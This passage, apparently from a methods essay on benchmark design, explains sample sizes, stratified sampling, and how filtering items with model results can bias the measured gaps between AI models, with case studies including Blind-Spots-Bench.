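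Wang also argues that even a very hard test needs as many items as any other once models solve some of its tasks and fail others. One success would be enough if the task were a famous open problem, because nobody could have solved it by luck.

#### Repeated attempts

Running each model several times per question reduces the error that comes from luck on individual attempts. Wang found that this error is typically larger than the error from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, he estimates that a question-by-question comparison can detect gaps as small as about 8 points with one attempt per question, and 2 to 4 points when averaging over many attempts.

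If half the variance in the 1,950-item example comes from luck, the builder would need only about 1,170 items with five attempts per item. Total attempts would rise from about 3,900 to 11,700, so this makes sense only if writing and checking items costs more than running models.

#### Comparing many models

These sample sizes are for two models chosen in advance. Readers of a leaderboard can compare every pair, and some pairs will differ by chance. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, could detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations between one pair of models with a sample of 100. After allowing for all 666 pairs among 37 models, it could detect only differences of at least 0.48. Detecting a difference of 0.28 with that allowance would take a sample nearly three times as large.

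Even a fairly large test can leave the top places undecided. Xu and colleagues calculated a range of plausible ranks for each of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified and put 13 of them in the leading group. They recommend publishing these ranges alongside the raw ranking.

### Choice of population and wasted effort

Every benchmark, even an unfiltered one, depends on which population of tasks its builder chooses to sample. Tasks from small US companies will probably produce a different gap between models than tasks from multinational banks. But readers can understand that choice and disagree with it. Someone who cares about banks can see that the test leaves them out, and can collect bank tasks without knowing which models were popular when the builder made the test. Filtering adds an effect that is much harder to describe.

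A stronger objection is that unfiltered samples waste effort on items both models solve. In a sample of 1,950 items with the same proportions as the table of 1,000, both models would solve about 1,640, and none of those would affect which model leads. But including them shows how rarely the choice of model makes a difference, which matters to anyone choosing one for everyday work.

A builder can learn this for less money by marking only the items on which the models' answers differ, or by taking fewer easy items and weighting them. If the builder only needs to know which model is better, not by how much, solved items are a waste, and a filtered or adaptive test may be a better use of the money.

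### The stratified design

1. Name the target population, as in the unfiltered design.
2. Define bands from information that doesn't depend on the models being compared, such as how long the task takes a skilled person or what share of students solve it. The results of older models from outside the comparison are a second-best choice.
3. Estimate each band's share of the population by classifying a random sample of tasks. Nobody has to run a model for this, so the sample can be large.
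4. Draw items at random within every band, including the easiest.
5. Run both models on all the chosen items and mark them.
6. Publish the gap and interval for each band, each band's share, and the total weighted by those shares.

The three-band example shows what such a report might look like, with 300 items per band and the models' errors independent within bands:

| Band | Share of population | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
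|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | +0.5 | −1.3 to +2.3 |
| Medium | 20% | +5.0 | −1.1 to +11.1 |
| Hard | 10% | +12.0 | +4.5 to +19.5 |
| Weighted total | 100% | +2.55 | +0.7 to +4.4 |

A is clearly ahead overall and on hard items, but the results for the medium and easy bands are inconclusive. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point gap in the medium band, the builder would need about 900 items in that band. Detecting the half-point gap in the easy band would take about 7,700. Most builders won't have enough items to detect a gap in every band, so they should decide in advance which bands matter most.

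Publishing the separate results also lets readers decide how much each result should count. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, reports results for eight tasks. The closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash lead on six by 3.8 to 8.4 points. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lead by 5.4 points at locating objects and by 1.4 at finding an object from a description. The overall gap between the two groups therefore depends on how much each task counts.

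### What to publish after filtering

Builders who can't avoid filtering can still give readers the means to judge its effect.

| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The rejected items, or a random sample of them | Run the compared models on them and estimate the gap in the full pool |
| If the items must stay private, the number rejected for each reason | Work out the retained share and a range of possible pool gaps |
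| Each filter model's answers to every candidate item, with its exact version and settings | See whose failures decided the selection, and try other rules |
| The selection rule, including the number of attempts per item and any exceptions | Repeat the selection on new items |
| Results on the items that would have qualified without each family's filter model | Check whether the filter put that family at a disadvantage |
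| Scores from new runs that played no part in the selection | Remove the part of the gap caused by regression toward the mean |

The rejected items are the most important entry in the table because only they let readers measure the gap in the full pool directly. Even the number of rejected items is useful. The accounting test uses 160 of the 599 tasks in its pool, and Claude Fable 5 led Muse Spark 1.1 by 3.8 points on those 160. If the two models scored the same on average on the 439 rejected tasks, the gap in the full pool would be about 1 point. If Fable also led by 3.8 points on the rejected tasks, the gap would be 3.8 points. Running both models on a random sample of the rejected tasks would show which figure is closer.

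Wang asks leaderboards to release results for each question, ideally from several attempts. Readers could then also calculate the interval for any pair of models.

For their Japanese medical-safety test, Liu and colleagues report the selection rule, which version of each model family filtered the items, and which versions they later scored. Where the same version was used for both, they propose checking whether it scores higher than other versions in its family, as it should if the filter favoured it. This check is easy to run, but versions also differ in ability, which could explain a higher score.

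A benchmark builder can also compare a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must come from the method or from chance. Re-running the filter model on a filtered benchmark is a test of this kind.

### A check on pre-filtered misinformation comments

Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared a pre-filtered set with a random one in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, which tested how well nine models could classify Reddit comments about three false or misleading claims. The models had to decide whether each comment spread the claim, corrected it or did neither.

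Lee and colleagues collected 65,173 comments. To find enough for each category, they asked GPT-4o to suggest candidates, and people made the final decisions. This gave 900 comments, 300 in each category. RoBERTa, which they trained on labelled examples from this set, scored 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model without such training, scored 0.50.

Pre-filtering with GPT-4o may have favoured comments that are easy for language models to recognise. To check, Lee and colleagues drew 900 other comments at random from the same collection and ran one of the nine models, BART-MNLI, on both sets. Its average confidence in its answers was 0.620 on the pre-filtered comments and 0.601 on the random ones, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. They concluded that the pre-filtering had caused no meaningful bias.

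This is good evidence that the filter barely changed BART-MNLI's confidence, but it doesn't show whether the filter changed the gap between any two models, such as RoBERTa and Claude Haiku. Nobody had labelled the random comments, so there were no accuracies to compare, and the other eight models didn't classify those comments.

Confidence is also a weak proxy for accuracy here. BART-MNLI scored only 0.33 in the main test, about what random guessing would score with three equally common categories, so its confidence may have little to do with which comments are easy. The pre-filtered set also had equal numbers in each category, while the random set had Reddit's natural mix, and this difference could have hidden an effect of the filter.

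Lee and colleagues also found that at least six of seven models agreed on only 25.2% of the pre-filtered comments, which suggests that most weren't trivially easy. Without the same figure for the random comments, we can't tell whether the pre-filtered ones were easier.

They could settle the question by labelling the random comments and running the other models on them. None of the nine models they compared came from OpenAI, so the GPT-4o filter at least didn't directly favour any of them.

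### Which results support which conclusions

Suppose model A leads model B on a filtered benchmark. Further tests could produce several patterns:

| Pattern | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| A also leads in an unfiltered sample and in most difficulty bands | A is better at the target tasks, by about the gap in the unfiltered sample |
| A leads only in the hard band | A is better at hard tasks, and its overall advantage depends on how common they are |
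| A's lead vanishes when other models do the filtering | The lead depended on the filter panel and is poor evidence that A is better |
| The filtered gap equals the pool gap divided by the retained share | The filter magnified a lead that already existed in the pool |

A lead only in the hard band doesn't prove that the models are equally able on easy items, because if B already solves 98.5% of the easy items, A can't lead by more than 1.5 points there. In the three-band example, A's odds of success are between 1.4 and 1.7 times B's in every band, even though the gap in points is 24 times as large in the hard band as in the easy one. The small gap in points is still the relevant one for a user whose tasks are mostly easy.

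If model A's lead over model B disappears under a new panel, the models may still not be equal. A strong new panel may have removed most of the items that separated them, or the new set may be too small to show a gap. To claim that two models are practically equal, a builder should decide beforehand what gap would be negligible, say 2 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies between −2 and +2.

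In the last pattern, the dropped items favoured neither model on balance. If the filtered gap is larger than the pool gap divided by the retained share, the dropped items favoured B, and if it is smaller, they favoured A. For example, DBRX led Llama-3-8B by 2.2 points on the full ARC science test. Gupta and colleagues kept 31% of the items, so the filtered gap would have been about 7 points if the dropped items had favoured neither model. It was 1.1 points, so the dropped items favoured DBRX.

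This comparison works best if the builder has results for the whole pool, because an estimate from a small random sample may be too imprecise. If the filter keeps a fifth of the pool, a pool gap of 2 points with a margin of error of 2 points predicts a filtered gap anywhere from 0 to 20 points.

### Blind-Spots-Bench

*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks that are easy for people, such as repeating a number exactly 31 times or counting the chess pieces in a picture. The paper reports that the best closed models are about 10 points more accurate than the best open-weight models, and that accuracy differs markedly even between models with similar scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten established tests.

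#### How the questions were chosen

In October 2025, students on a graduate AI course each proposed five questions that seemed easy for people but that leading chatbots had failed, for a total of about 287. The researchers removed duplicates, questions that were too hard for people and questions that models easily solved, which left 235.

Model results therefore shaped the selection twice, first when students looked for questions that models got wrong and again when the researchers removed questions that models solved easily. Santelmo and colleagues acknowledge that the students mainly tried to challenge two frontier models, and that the questions may be biased towards those models' weaknesses.

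The question set and charts of each model's average score on each question are public. All the text answers come from four new runs per model, so the scores don't include the original failures. But the paper doesn't name the two models, define "easily solved", or give the number of attempts each question received or the number of questions removed for each reason. It also doesn't report results with the questions aimed at a particular model family left out, or include a record of the questions students tried that chatbots answered correctly.

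#### What the scores show

| Question type | Number | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 108 | GPT-5.5, 84.0% | GLM-5.2, 73.8% | 10.2 |
| Picture and text, answered in text | 43 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 66.9% | Qwen3.5-122B, 48.8% | 18.1 |
| Image generation | 84 | Gemini 3 Pro Image, 54.8% | None tested | n/a |

More than a third of the questions ask for an image, and these provide no evidence about the gap because the researchers tested no open-weight image generators. The headline figure comes mainly from the 108 text questions. If the two scores are treated as independent, the published standard errors give an interval for the gap of about 1 to 20 points, though a question-by-question comparison would probably narrow it. For the 43 picture questions, the same calculation gives an interval from just below 0 to about 37 points.

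The 10-point figure also applies only to the best closed models. On text, GPT-5.4 leads GLM-5.2 by 5.1 points, and GPT-5.2 trails GLM-5.2 by 3.2. When models could run Python code, GPT-5.4 fell to 73.6% and GLM-5.2 rose to 75.0%, putting GLM-5.2 ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro still led GLM-5.2 by 11 points.

#### Readings that remain open

The best closed models may be better at simple questions in general. On the text and picture questions together, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Qwen3.5-397B by 13 to 15 points in each of the benchmark's three broad categories (objects and space, abstract reasoning, and language and knowledge). But all three categories contain questions chosen because models failed them, so these leads don't establish that there is a gap in an unfiltered sample.

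The lead could also be real but much smaller on ordinary simple questions. Suppose students tried ten questions for every one that a chatbot failed, and the compared models did equally well on the other nine. A 10-point gap on the failures would then be a 1-point gap on everything the students tried. Removing 52 of the 287 questions matters less. If neither model had an advantage on those 52, restoring them would reduce the gap from about 10 points to 8.

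If two models are exactly equal on the whole pool, dilution can't explain a gap between them on the selected questions, because zero divided by any share is still zero. Equal scores on the Artificial Analysis index don't show that two models are equal on the pool, because the index covers different tasks. Santelmo and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned open-weight models for widely used tests. That would fit the results, but so would a small general gap on simple questions, magnified by the selection.

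The choice of target models could have widened or narrowed the gap. If both targets were closed, later models from the same companies may share some of their weaknesses, in which case the benchmark would understate the closed models' lead. If one was open-weight, models related to it may have lost points instead.

Some of the original failures may also have been due to chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both available when the students wrote their questions, solved 70.6% and 60.4% of the text questions in the new runs. Different settings could also explain part of these results, and the students may have used other models.

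A new set of questions could distinguish between these readings. Other students could write simple questions of the same kinds without trying them on a chatbot, and the researchers could keep every question that is clear and has a correct answer. If the models disagreed on 20% of them, about 150 text questions would be enough to detect a 10-point gap, and about 620 would be enough to detect a 5-point gap. Detecting a 1-point gap would take about 7,800 questions if the models disagreed on 10% of them.
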